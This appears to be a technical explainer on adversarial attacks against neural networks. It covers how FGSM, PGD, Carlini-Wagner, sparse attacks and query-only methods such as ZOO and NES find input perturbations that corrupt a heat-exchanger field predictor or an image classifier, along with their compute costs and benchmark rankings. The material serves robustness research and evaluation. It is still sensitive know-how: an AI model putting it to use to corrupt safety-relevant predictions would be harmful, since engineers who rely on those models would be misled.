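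A smaller inefficiency, common in attack code, is computing derivatives with respect to the network's weights. Training requires these, but an attack requires only the derivatives with respect to the input. Unless the programmer turns the weight derivatives off, the backward pass computes both, which roughly doubles its arithmetic in most layers.

None of these explanations is certain, because the paper does not break down the 50 milliseconds. The networks take mesh coordinates as an input, so one could separate these explanations from the effect of output size by computing the loss on 400 mesh points, then on all 3,977, and comparing the ratio of gradient time to forward time. The cheap gradient principle implies that the ratio should stay roughly flat, or fall as fixed overhead becomes a smaller share of the total time.

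The turbulence attack by Dai and colleagues took 30 gradient steps through a network with over 500 times as many outputs as the heat exchanger model. This shows that gradients remained usable at that size, but not how much computation each step required.

### What does grow with the output

The constant multiplies the arithmetic in the forward pass, which often does grow with the output. How much it grows depends on the network's design. If MIMONet had to predict ten times as many mesh points, it would run its decoder ten times as often. A gradient would then need about ten times as much arithmetic, but so would every query by an attacker without gradients. In POD-DeepONet, each extra output value adds only 32 multiplications, one for each stored pattern that the network combines.

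Memory is a more serious limit. In the worked example, the backward pass needed $s_1$ and $s_2$ to compute the derivatives of the squares, so the forward pass had to keep them. A network must keep such values, called activations, for nearly all its layers. According to Gasnikov and colleagues, computing the gradient quickly requires this extra memory, which in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of operations.

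Based on its layer sizes, MIMONet stores roughly 2,800 values per mesh point. At four bytes each, that is about 45 megabytes for the whole field, which any modern graphics card can hold. On a mesh of a million points, the same network would need about 11 gigabytes. The weather study mentioned earlier used a smaller version of GraphCast for its gradients because of this growth in memory.

Running a model repeatedly adds to both the time and the memory needed to compute a gradient. In a weather forecast, where each predicted state becomes the next input, the gradient of a loss on the final state has to pass back through every step. One GraphCast state takes 0.94 gigabytes at four bytes per value, so a forecast of 38 steps would produce about 36 gigabytes of states, not counting activations inside the network.

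Diffusion models have the same problem within a single prediction. They turn random noise into an output by running a denoising network many times. If sampling takes 50 runs, an exact gradient through the sampler must go back through all 50. With a constant of 3, the gradient takes as much compute as 150 runs of the network, although the output may be no larger than that of a model that runs its network once. If the diffusion model also forecasts in 38 steps of 50 runs each, one gradient passes through 1,900 runs.

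An attacker who also differentiates through a physics solver, as the full L3 objective requires, may get inaccurate gradients. Many solvers choose the size of each time step from an estimate of the error in the solution. Sapienza and colleagues give an example in which the exact solution is constant, so the estimated error is zero and the steps keep getting longer. The derivative is not constant, and those steps are too long to compute it accurately. Forward mode returned 6,278 when the correct answer was about 213. Including the derivative's error in the choice of step size fixed the problem but required extra steps that the solution alone would not have needed.

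### Trading memory for time

Sun's method of saving memory is generally called checkpointing, which means storing only some of the intermediate states and recomputing the others. In a simulation of 100 steps that keeps every tenth state, the backward pass first reruns the last ten steps from state 90, stores their results temporarily, and carries the derivatives back to state 90. It then discards those results and does the same from state 80, and so on to the start. At any moment it holds about 20 states instead of 100.

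Checkpointing runs nearly every step forward twice. If an ordinary gradient takes three times as much computation as a forward pass, checkpointing raises that to about four times. In Sun's solver, it added only 15 per cent to the time. Programmers can also apply the method to the layers of a network, or use more elaborate schedules to choose which states to keep, minimising recomputation for a given amount of memory. The recomputed values are the same as the originals, so the gradient loses no accuracy.

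### Objectives that need many gradients

Computation time does rise with $m$ if the attacker needs a separate gradient for each output. Some attacks on classifiers compute one gradient per class to find the label that is easiest to reach, which takes 10 backward passes for a digit classifier. Doing the same for the heat exchanger, to find which of the 15,908 values is easiest to push past a safety limit, would take the 95 seconds in the table above.

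Forward mode is the obvious choice when the input is small. With 102 inputs, for example, 102 sweeps give the derivatives of every output. It does not help with a street scene, which has millions of inputs and outputs. If each output depends on only a few inputs, and the attacker knows which, one sweep can compute several rows or columns of the Jacobian. Sapienza and colleagues describe a Jacobian whose only non-zero entries are in the first row, the first column and the diagonal. Two forward sweeps and one reverse sweep recover all of it, however large it is. Many neural networks mix information from the whole input into every output, so their Jacobians have no such pattern to exploit.

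Often the attacker can choose an objective that avoids the problem. For instance, an attacker can find the input direction that a network amplifies most by starting from a random direction $v$ and repeatedly replacing it with $J^{\top}(Jv)$, rescaled to length 1. Computing $Jv$ takes one forward-mode sweep, and multiplying the result by $J^{\top}$ takes one reverse-mode sweep. Each round would take about 12 milliseconds on the heat exchanger, and it would still take two sweeps for a field with millions of values.

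## How do FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner work on a field, and how long do they take?

The time a gradient attack takes depends on how many gradients it computes. FGSM computes one, PGD perhaps a hundred, and Carlini-Wagner thousands. Researchers developed all three for classifiers. To spoil a field, an attacker has to replace the classification loss with a measure of field error, and FGSM doesn't work if that measure is L1.

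### FGSM takes one signed step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) for budgets that limit the largest change to any input. They approximate the loss near the input by a straight line:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla L(x)^{\top}\delta .$$

If every input may move by up to $\epsilon$, the right-hand side is largest when each one moves by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

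$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x)) .$$

For a field, let $y$ be the reference field and $e = F(x) - y$ the current error. With half the squared length of $e$ as the loss, the attacker

1. runs a forward pass and subtracts $y$ to get $e$;
2. runs a backward pass from $e$ to get $J^{\top}e$;
3. adds $\epsilon$ to every input whose entry in $J^{\top}e$ is positive and subtracts $\epsilon$ where it is negative.

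The gradient of the small network from the previous section was $(24, 12)$ at the input $(1, 2)$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, FGSM moves the input to $(1.1, 2.1)$. The straight-line approximation predicts that the loss will rise from 3 to 6.6, but it rises to 8.26 because the loss curves upwards.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large effect of such a small change to the number of inputs. If a weighted sum has $d$ inputs and weights of average size $a$, a signed step shifts it by $\epsilon a d$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $a = 0.1$, the shift is 0.1 with the heat exchanger's 102 inputs and about 150 with the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet photograph. Larger networks often have smaller weights, so the real difference is less extreme. Still, small changes add up over far fewer inputs in the heat exchanger, which may be one reason why attacks on it use large changes to a few inputs.

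FGSM finds the worst permitted change exactly for logistic regression, because the loss depends on one weighted sum of the inputs. A field has many outputs, and the best change for one may be wrong for another. Even if a network were linear, one signed step might not find the largest field error. That error lies at a corner of the permitted box, where every input has moved by $\pm\epsilon$, and a box with 102 inputs has $2^{102}$ corners, or about $5 \times 10^{30}$.

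### With L1, the first gradient is zero

Half the squared L1 has the gradient

$$\nabla_{\delta}\, \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x)\rVert^2 = J(x+\delta)^{\top}\big(F(x+\delta)-F(x)\big).$$

At $\delta = 0$ the two outputs are the same, so the bracket and the gradient are both zero, however sensitive the network is. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original input. PGD never moves if it starts at $\delta = 0$. L1 is never negative, so it has its minimum of zero at the unperturbed input. Leaving out the square does not help, because the gradient then becomes zero divided by zero.

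Sun therefore starts L1 attacks from a tiny non-zero perturbation. An attacker can also make FGSM work by adding a little random noise before computing the gradient.

L2 and L3 normally avoid the trap because a trained network is never perfectly accurate. At the start, the gradient of L2 is $J^{\top}(F(x)-G(x))$, which points in a direction that increases the existing error. That error is only about 1.5 per cent for the heat-exchanger networks, but FGSM ignores the size of the gradient and still takes a full step. The direction of that step therefore depends on a small error that may have little to do with the network's worst weakness.

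Rounding can hide a zero gradient. If the stored copy of $F(x)$ differs from a fresh forward pass in the last decimal place, the gradient is tiny instead of zero. FGSM then takes a full-size step in a direction set by rounding error, and the attack appears to run normally. An attacker can detect this by checking the length of the first gradient before taking its sign.

### PGD repeats the step and projects

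Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces one large step with many small ones and computes a new gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x^{t}))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$, the projection, moves the input to the nearest point inside the budget. On a field, one run goes as follows:

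1. Start from a random perturbation inside the budget.
2. Compute the error field $e$ with a forward pass and $J^{\top}e$ with a backward pass.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$, along the signs of the gradient for an L-infinity budget or along the gradient divided by its length for an L2 budget.
4. Project. For L-infinity, clip every change to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. For L2, shrink the whole perturbation to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer.
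5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the most damaging perturbation found so far.

Attack code often mistakenly returns the final perturbation, which may not be the best one from the run. A restart repeats the whole run from a different random perturbation.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. The runs ended at many different perturbations, about as far apart as random points in the box, but with very similar losses. They conjecture that no other attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, though they accept that isolated inputs with much higher loss could exist. Their evidence comes from classifiers with ten outputs, and it is unclear whether the error of a flow field behaves the same way.

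### Near the start, PGD finds the most amplified direction

For a small perturbation, $F(x+\delta)-F(x) \approx J\delta$, so the L1 gradient is approximately $J^{\top}J\delta$. Suppose the attacker has an L2 budget and, instead of adding the gradient to the old perturbation, replaces the old one with the gradient rescaled to length $\epsilon$. Sun writes this update as

$$\delta_{k+1} = \epsilon\,\frac{J^{\top}J\delta_k}{\lVert J^{\top}J\delta_k\rVert} .$$

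Apart from the scale, this is power iteration, the method from the end of the previous section. Each multiplication by $J^{\top}J$ enlarges the most amplified part of $\delta$ faster than the rest, until $\delta$ contains little else.

Take a model with two inputs, two outputs and the Jacobian

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^{\top}J = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

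Raising both inputs together amplifies the change threefold, since $J$ turns $(1,1)$ into $(3,3)$. Moving them in opposite directions amplifies it by only 1, since $(1,-1)$ stays $(1,-1)$. Starting with a change to the first input alone gives:

| Step | Perturbation, scaled to length 1 | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 2.236 |
| 1 | (0.781, 0.625) | 2.984 |
| 2 | (0.716, 0.698) | 2.9998 |
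| Limit | (0.707, 0.707) | 3 |

The starting point $(1,0)$ contains equal amounts of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Each step multiplies the $(1,1)$ part by 9 and leaves the $(1,-1)$ part unchanged, so after two steps the ratio is 81 to 1. Ordinary PGD instead adds $\alpha$ times the raw gradient to the old perturbation. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it multiplies the two parts by 1.9 and 1.1 at each step, so it needs about eight steps to reach the same ratio. Both versions slow down when the two largest amplifications are close.

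Signed steps with an L-infinity budget have no such guarantee. In this example the best corner is $(\epsilon, \epsilon)$, which moves the output by $4.24\epsilon$. But from a start such as $(0.010, -0.009)$, the gradient is proportional to $(1.4, -0.5)$. Its signs are $(1,-1)$, and every later gradient has the same signs, so PGD ends at $(\epsilon,-\epsilon)$, which moves the output by only $1.41\epsilon$. If starts are uniformly random in the box, about one in ten ends there. Restarts can therefore help even when the model is linear, since the chance that three independent starts all end there is about one in a thousand.

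The link with power iteration holds only while the Jacobian stays roughly constant, and only for L1. The gradients of L2 and L3 contain an extra term from the network's existing error, and this term dominates at first.

Sun compared additive and replacement updates in L3 attacks with finite budgets. On Burgers, replacement reached the edge of the budget within a few steps and found large errors quickly. The additive versions spent many early steps moving outwards, but eventually came close to replacement and did slightly better in a few settings. Replacement also did well on Darcy flow. On Navier–Stokes it fell far behind, and additive steepest ascent gave the largest average error. Sun's explanation is that many perturbations cause large errors on Burgers, whereas those that do so on Navier–Stokes lie in a narrow region that a large jump can leave. If so, restarts would be more valuable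 on Navier–Stokes than you would expect from the classifier results of Mądry and colleagues.

### Step size, step count and restarts limit what PGD can reach

After $T$ signed steps of size $\alpha$, no input has moved more than $\alpha T$ from where the run began. An attacker with a budget of one standard deviation who takes 100 steps of 0.005 can move an input by at most half the budget. For an input to cross from one side of the box to the other, $\alpha T$ must be at least $2\epsilon$.

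Large steps cause a different problem. With a fixed $\alpha$, an input inside the box can only move back and forth by $\alpha$, so the attack cannot settle on a value in between. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) uses a typical setting for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255. An input can move from the centre of the box to its edge in four steps, and the attack uses the rest of its 1,000 steps to change direction.

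Auto-PGD (APGD) adjusts the step size as it runs, and *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) uses the same rule. The step size starts at $2\epsilon$ and halves at preset checkpoints if too few recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the best loss has improved since the last checkpoint nor the step size changed there. The paper's attack takes 100 steps per restart and begins the first one at the centre of the permitted box. That centre is the unperturbed input unless the limits on valid inputs cut off part of the box, so an attacker who switched to L1 without changing the start would waste the whole first run.

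Another common change is to add momentum, which carries part of the previous direction into the next step. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of how PGD runs develop, attributes steadier gradient directions and stronger attacks to momentum.

If an attack searches too little, a model can look safer against a larger budget than a smaller one. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) ran APGD on 700 ImageNet photographs with a limit on the sum of all changes. One version also capped each change at 64/255. Any perturbation allowed with the cap is also allowed without it, so a perfect search could not do better with the cap. After one run, though, the capped attack succeeded 4 percentage points more often, because the cap had made the search easier. After five runs with different random seeds the gap was 2 points, with 18 photographs successfully attacked only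 with the cap and 4 only without it. The same kind of failure occurred on POD-DeepONet, where the measured success rate fell when the attacker could change five inputs instead of three.

### Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest sufficient change

PGD fixes the size of the perturbation and looks for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fix the damage and look for the smallest perturbation that causes it. Their attack minimises

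$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + c\, f(x+\delta),$$

where $f$ is a penalty that reaches zero or below exactly when the attack succeeds, and the weight $c$ sets how much success matters relative to size. For a classifier, $f$ measures how far the score of the attacker's chosen class trails the highest other score. For a field, the attacker can choose a relative error $E$ and a threshold $\tau$, such as 30 per cent, and minimise

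$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + c\,\max\big(\tau - E(x+\delta),\, 0\big).$$

While the error is below $\tau$, the penalty adjusts the perturbation to increase the error. Once the error passes $\tau$, the penalty and its gradient become zero, and the first term shrinks the perturbation until the error drops below $\tau$ again. The search therefore stays close to the smallest perturbation that still pushes the error past $\tau$.

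The right value of $c$ is unknown in advance. Suppose a single input changes by $\delta \ge 0$, the error is $2\delta$ and the threshold is 1, so the smallest change that reaches the threshold is $\delta = 0.5$. For $c$ below 0.5, the minimum lies at $\delta = c$. With $c = 0.2$, the search stops at $\delta = 0.2$ and the error reaches only 0.4. Any $c$ of at least 0.5 gives the correct answer, $\delta = 0.5$. On a real network, a large $c$ makes the early steps push the error towards the threshold regardless of the perturbation's size, and the attack can settle on a larger perturbation than necessary.

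Carlini and Wagner therefore wrap the minimisation in an outer search:

1. Choose a value of $c$ and minimise the objective by gradient descent.
2. If the attack succeeds, try a smaller $c$. If it fails, try a larger one.
3. After a fixed number of values, return the smallest successful perturbation.

In 70 per cent of test cases, taking the smallest $c$ that works gave a perturbation within 5 per cent of the best obtainable with any $c$. In 98 per cent of cases, it was within 30 per cent of the best.

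Each input must also stay in its valid range. Carlini and Wagner ensure this without clipping by writing a pixel as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$ and optimising $w$, which can take any value while the pixel stays between 0 and 1. A heat-exchanger input with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ could similarly be written as $\mu + s\tanh w$. This would fail near the ends of the channel, where the original flux is more than one standard deviation below the mean and no $w$ can reproduce it. The formula would therefore change those inputs even if the attacker didn't want to.

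This search also needs a small random start if $E$ measures the distance from the original prediction, because the gradient of $E$ is undefined at the unperturbed input. If the attacker squares $E$, both terms of the objective have zero gradient there, so the random start is still needed. Carlini and Wagner also use several random starts to avoid getting stuck at a poor local minimum.

An engineer might use the result to find, for example, how far the sensor readings must drift before the predicted field is 30 per cent wrong. With PGD, the engineer would have to run the attack again with different budgets to find this.

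### Counting passes

Every gradient needs one forward and one backward pass. The table shows how long one attack takes if each gradient takes 6 milliseconds, as estimated by arithmetic, or 50 milliseconds, as Roy and colleagues report. The shorter Carlini-Wagner search tries nine values of $c$ with 1,000 steps each, as in *Adversarial Examples can be Effective Data Augmentation for Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2021). The longer one tries 20 values with 10,000 steps each, as in the original Carlini-Wagner paper.

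| Attack | Gradients | Passes | At 6 ms | At 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 2 | 6 ms | 50 ms |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 200 | 0.6 s | 5 s |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 10 starts | 1,000 | 2,000 | 6 s | 50 s |
| Carlini-Wagner, 9 × 1,000 steps | 9,000 | 18,000 | 54 s | 7.5 min |
| Carlini-Wagner, 20 × 10,000 steps | 200,000 | 400,000 | 20 min | 2.8 h |

Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each input. It got to 95 per cent of the optimum within 1,000 steps in 92 per cent of cases, but they ran 10,000 steps for completeness.

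These times are for attacking one input at a time. Carlini and Wagner ran hundreds of L2 attacks at once on a graphics processor, which was 10 to 100 times faster. Batching should also help the heat-exchanger networks if fixed software overhead accounts for most of the 50 milliseconds. It would not help an attacker who reruns a conventional solver at every step to compute L3. Nine thousand solver runs of 45 to 90 minutes each would take 9 to 18 months if run one after another, so Carlini-Wagner on L3 is practical only with a fast solver.

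### Why PGD does badly when only a few inputs may change

Unlike an L2 or L-infinity budget, a $k$-sparse budget is not convex. When $k = 1$, an attack may change only the first input or only the second, but the average of those two perturbations changes both and exceeds the limit. PGD moves in small steps, and within the budget such steps can get from one perturbation to the other only by passing through the unperturbed input.

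The usual projection keeps the $k$ largest changes and sets the others to zero. Suppose $k = 1$, the current perturbation is $(0.5, 0)$, the step size is 0.1 and the gradient is $(1, 3)$. The step gives $(0.6, 0.3)$, which the projection reduces to $(0.6, 0)$. The second input has three times the effect, but PGD discards its change every time because it is smaller than the change to the first input. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, say that PGD with this projection, known as PGD0, is very likely to get trapped in this way.

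Their own attack separates the choice of inputs from the size of the changes. It writes the perturbation as $\delta = p \odot m$, where $p$ holds a proposed change for every input, $m$ is a mask of zeros and ones that selects $k$ of them, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The attack updates $p$ with signed gradient steps. It also updates a continuous score for each input by gradient, and the mask selects the $k$ inputs with the highest scores. An input's score can therefore rise over many steps before the mask selects it. If the mask stays the same for three steps and the attack has not succeeded, the attack resets the scores to random values.

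Zhong and Liu tested this on CIFAR-10, changing up to 20 of the 1,024 pixels in each image. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier still labelled correctly, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Sparse-RS is a random search that uses only queries.

| How the classifier was trained | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD, better of two versions | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
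| Against L-infinity attacks (GD) | 25.2 | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Against L2 attacks (PORT) | 17.2 | 5.8 | 10.5 |
| Against Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 78.0 | 75.3 | 36.2 |

Sparse-PGD beats PGD0 in every row, but a search that uses no gradients beats both in the second and fourth rows. The last classifier had been trained on perturbations found by Sparse-PGD, and its gradients were no longer much help in finding adversarial perturbations. Testing it with only gradient attacks would have made it look twice as robust as it was.

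*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) examines why the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a sparse attack, which changes few inputs but changes each a lot. The gradient gives a straight-line approximation of the loss, which holds only for small changes. If one input moves by $v$ and has gradient $g_i$, the change in the loss can differ from the predicted $g_i v$ by up to $\lambda_i v^2/2$, where $\lambda_i$ bounds how fast the gradient changes. With $g_i = 0.2$ and $\lambda_i = 1$, a change of 0.1 should raise the loss by 0.02, give or take 0.005. For a change of 1, the predicted rise is 0.2, give or take 0.5, so the loss could fall instead.

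Measurements support this. On nine CIFAR-10 classifiers, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet models it ranged from −0.21 to 0.04. The gradient was somewhat better at predicting which way to change a pixel. Setting each of a pixel's three colour values to its maximum or minimum gives eight combinations, and the gradient's signs matched the best one in 26 to 36 per cent of cases on the same CIFAR-10 classifiers, against 12.5 per cent by chance.

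The attack built on these findings, Gradient-guided Random Search, keeps a current set of $k$ pixels. At each step it proposes swapping some of them for others, using the gradient to favour promising swaps and to set the new pixels' values. It accepts the swap only if a forward pass shows that the loss improves. When every proposal was accepted instead, the attack failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more of the images. In 17 of 18 main tests, the attack beat a combination of Sparse-RS and two versions of Sparse-PGD or came within one point of it. It needed less than half of that combination's maximum computation.

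On a field with the L1 objective, the gradient at the start is zero for every input, so it cannot be used to rank them, but the columns of the Jacobian can. To first order, changing input $i$ alone by $v$ moves the output by $|v|$ times the length of column $i$. When several inputs change, their columns can reinforce or cancel each other. Both columns in the two-by-two example have length 2.24, but changing both inputs by 1 moves the output by 4.24 if the changes have the same sign and by 1.41 if they have opposite signs. Ranking the heat exchanger's 102 inputs separately is therefore enough for $k = 1$, as long as the network is close to linear, but not for $k = 3$, where there are 171,700 possible sets of inputs.

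Another group of attacks replaces the count of changed inputs with a smooth formula that has a useful gradient. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives one example:

$$\sum_i \left(1 - e^{-\delta_i^2/(2\sigma^2)}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, a change of 1 counts as almost exactly 1, a change of 0.05 counts as 0.12, and an unchanged input counts as 0. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the sum approaches the true count. The σ-zero attack minimises a smooth count of this kind and, like Carlini-Wagner, looks for the smallest perturbation that works.

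### How the attacks rank with equal numbers of passes

Papers that introduce a new attack often give it more passes than its rivals. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks with a limit of 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined. It scored each attack from 0 to 100 by how close its perturbations came to the smallest that any of the attacks found. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity norm. BIM is essentially PGD without the random start, and the last two rows come from the list of worst performers.

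| Attack | Score | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 97.5 | 775 | 755 | 712 |
| BIM | 94.6 | 999 | 989 | 692 |
| PDPGD | 90.8 | 992 | 992 | 285 |
| FGSM | 62.9 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 62.5 | 1,321 | 640 | 2,314 |

Plain PGD came between BIM and PDPGD. It took 282 seconds, less than half as long as BIM, even though the two used almost the same number of passes. FGSM needed more than one gradient because the benchmark repeated it with different budgets to find the smallest one that worked.

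Carlini-Wagner scored low partly because of the limit on passes. Cinà and colleagues had to fit its whole search over $c$ into 2,000 passes, when even the shorter search in the time table needs 18,000. The ranking shows that Carlini-Wagner is a poor choice for an attacker with little time, but it is weak evidence of how the attack would do with more.

*Sequential Difference Maximization* gave every attack 1,000 steps and found smaller differences. Its new attack, which splits the search into stages, beat PGD by 3.5 percentage points, the Carlini-Wagner entry by 3.8, and two versions of APGD by 2.8 and 1.6. The Carlini-Wagner entry was probably PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss rather than their full search, since all the attacks had a fixed budget.

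Cinà and colleagues found that none of the first-placed attacks used a fixed step size, and that nearly all the leading ones set the step size independently of the gradient's size. Restarts could hurt under a tight limit on passes. One software library's version of APGD ran from five starting points instead of one, used up its passes early, and scored 26 with the L1 norm, against 91 for the original code. Among sparse attacks, σ-zero came first with 98.4, against 66.7 for PGD0, but the comparison did not include Sparse-PGD. When *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested σ-zero with a fixed number of changed pixels, it did much worse than Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS combined. Zhong and Liu also found that adaptive step sizes and momentum did not improve their sparse attack, so what works for L-infinity attacks does not work for every budget.

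All these rankings come from classifiers, and on a field the choice of loss may matter more than the choice of algorithm. Even on ImageNet, two implementations of APGD scored 39 and 97 with the L-infinity norm, and Cinà and colleagues identified the loss function as the difference between them. Sun's comparison of L1 and L3 on Burgers also suggests that the choice of loss is important.

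## How do attacks that only query the model search for a perturbation?

Query-only attacks differ in how they use the model's outputs. Some estimate the gradient from many loss values, then run PGD or Carlini-Wagner with the estimate. Others try changes to the input and keep the ones that raise the loss. If the model returns only a final decision, the attacker has no loss to measure and instead looks for the point where the decision changes.

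### Nudging one input at a time

The simplest way to estimate a gradient is to move each input slightly in both directions and compare the losses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on this formula:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x+he_i)-L(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ changes only input $i$, and $h$ is a small step. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, a term for methods that use a function's values but not its derivatives. In the small network worked by hand earlier, the first entry of the gradient was 24. With $h = 0.01$, the two losses are 3.2448 and 2.7648, so the formula also gives 24.

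Estimating each entry of the gradient takes two queries, so a full gradient takes $2d$. That is 204 queries for the heat exchanger and 301,056 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. Chen and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, an image classifier with 268,203 input values, so one gradient would take 536,406 queries. At 10 milliseconds per query, that is about an hour and a half, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

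ZOO updates the input without first estimating the full gradient. Each iteration picks 128 coordinates of the input at random, estimates the slope of the loss along each one with two queries (256 in total), and changes only those coordinates. The loss is the Carlini-Wagner penalty, rewritten to use the log of the output probabilities because the attacker can't see the network's raw scores.

On MNIST digits, ZOO succeeded every time, with perturbations almost as small as those of the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack (average L2 norm 1.50 against 1.48), but it took about three times as long to run. On Inception-v3, Chen and colleagues limited ZOO to 1,500 iterations per photograph, which meant 384,000 queries and about 20 minutes. It succeeded on 88.9 per cent of photographs, against 100 per cent for the white-box attack, and its perturbations were about three times as large in L2 norm.

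### Moving all the inputs in random directions

Ilyas and colleagues instead moved every input at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), does not breed a population of candidates, despite the name. It follows the random-direction recipe from the first section, but queries a pair of points for each direction $u_i$, a small step $\sigma$ to either side of the input:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\,u_i$$

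The pairing cancels the part of the loss that is the same on both sides, including the effect of its curvature.

The simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) attack in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) is nearly the same as NES, but it draws each entry of a direction as $+1$ or $-1$ rather than from a normal distribution. Uesato and colleagues also tried NES and ZOO, and believe the choice among the three matters relatively little.

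To see how accurate the estimate is, suppose $\sigma$ is small enough for the loss to be nearly straight between the two points. Each pair then contributes $(\nabla L \cdot u_i)\,u_i$. On average this equals the true gradient, but any one direction $u_i$ lies mostly at right angles to it, and everything at right angles is noise. For normal directions, the average squared error of the estimate is

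$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g-\nabla L\rVert^2 = \frac{d+1}{n}\,\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 .$$

For SPSA, $d+1$ becomes $d-1$. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 for a perfect direction and 0 for a useless one, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d+1}} .$$

Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries, or 25 pairs, per estimate. This gives a cosine of about 0.01 for Inception-v3 and would give about 0.44 for the heat exchanger.

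The attack still works because a signed PGD step moves all 268,203 inputs. If the gradient is spread fairly evenly, a cosine of 0.01 means that about 50.3 per cent of the signs are right. The step therefore moves about 1,600 more inputs in the right direction than in the wrong one, whereas 25 pairs of ZOO queries estimate the gradient for only 25 inputs. Ilyas and colleagues say the attack needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than coordinate methods, though they didn't run the two attacks under the same conditions.

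The noise also averages out over successive steps. Their typical attack took 11,550 queries. If the gradient stayed the same throughout, combining that many queries would give an estimate with a cosine of about 0.15 to the true gradient.

Ilyas and colleagues also cite a theorem that the number of directions needed to estimate the gradient's length does not depend on $d$. This is consistent with the formula above because the theorem applies to the vector of $n$ measured slopes, whose length reflects the gradient's length. It gives no such guarantee for the $d$-dimensional direction that the attacker builds from those slopes.

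With L1 as the loss, each pair nearly cancels at the original input, so the attacker again needs a small random start.

### Why the input size matters and the output size does not

The attacker wants $\nabla L$, which has $d$ entries regardless of how many outputs the model has. Each pair of queries measures the slope along one direction, which gives one equation for those $d$ unknowns. Without prior knowledge of the gradient, the attacker needs $d$ such equations to determine it exactly.

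The attacker reduces the $m$ outputs of each query to a single loss value, so a full gradient for the heat exchanger takes 204 queries however fine its mesh is. An attacker who keeps all $m$ outputs also gets information about the Jacobian that the single value doesn't contain.

The next table uses the formulas above to compare the two input sizes.

| What the attacker wants | Queries at $d=102$ | Queries at $d=150{,}528$ |
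|---|---|---|
| Random directions, cosine 0.1 | 2 | 3,041 |
| Random directions, cosine 0.5 | 69 | 100,353 |
| Random directions, cosine 0.9 | 878 | 1,283,458 |
| Every input nudged both ways | 204 | 301,056 |

Random directions quickly give a rough estimate of the gradient. Nudging each input in turn takes fewer queries to get an accurate estimate, because random directions partly repeat one another. This is practical for the heat exchanger, which has only 102 inputs and takes 0.4 seconds at 2 milliseconds per query. At the same speed, 301,056 queries would take ten minutes.

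### Searching a smaller space

An attacker can reduce the number of unknowns by restricting the perturbation to certain patterns. The attacker writes the perturbation as $\delta = Dy$, where $y$ is a list of $r$ numbers and $D$ is a fixed rule that turns $y$ into a full-size perturbation. The attacker then needs the gradient with respect to $y$, which has $r$ entries instead of $d$.

For Inception-v3, Chen and colleagues searched over images of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them to full size, which cut the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) draws its random directions from slowly varying wave patterns. It also describes earlier attacks that used the main directions of variation in the data, or the compressed representation inside a trained auto-encoder.

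The saving depends on how much of the gradient the smaller space contains. If it holds a share $q$ of the gradient's squared length, the cosine becomes roughly

$$\sqrt{q}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+r+1}} .$$

A randomly chosen space contains only $r/d$ of the gradient's squared length, which cancels the benefit of searching fewer dimensions. With 11,550 queries on Inception-v3, searching 3,072 patterns gives a better direction than searching the full space if the patterns contain more than about 3 per cent of the gradient's squared length. Smooth patterns may well exceed that share for photographs, where neighbouring pixels often affect the output in similar ways.

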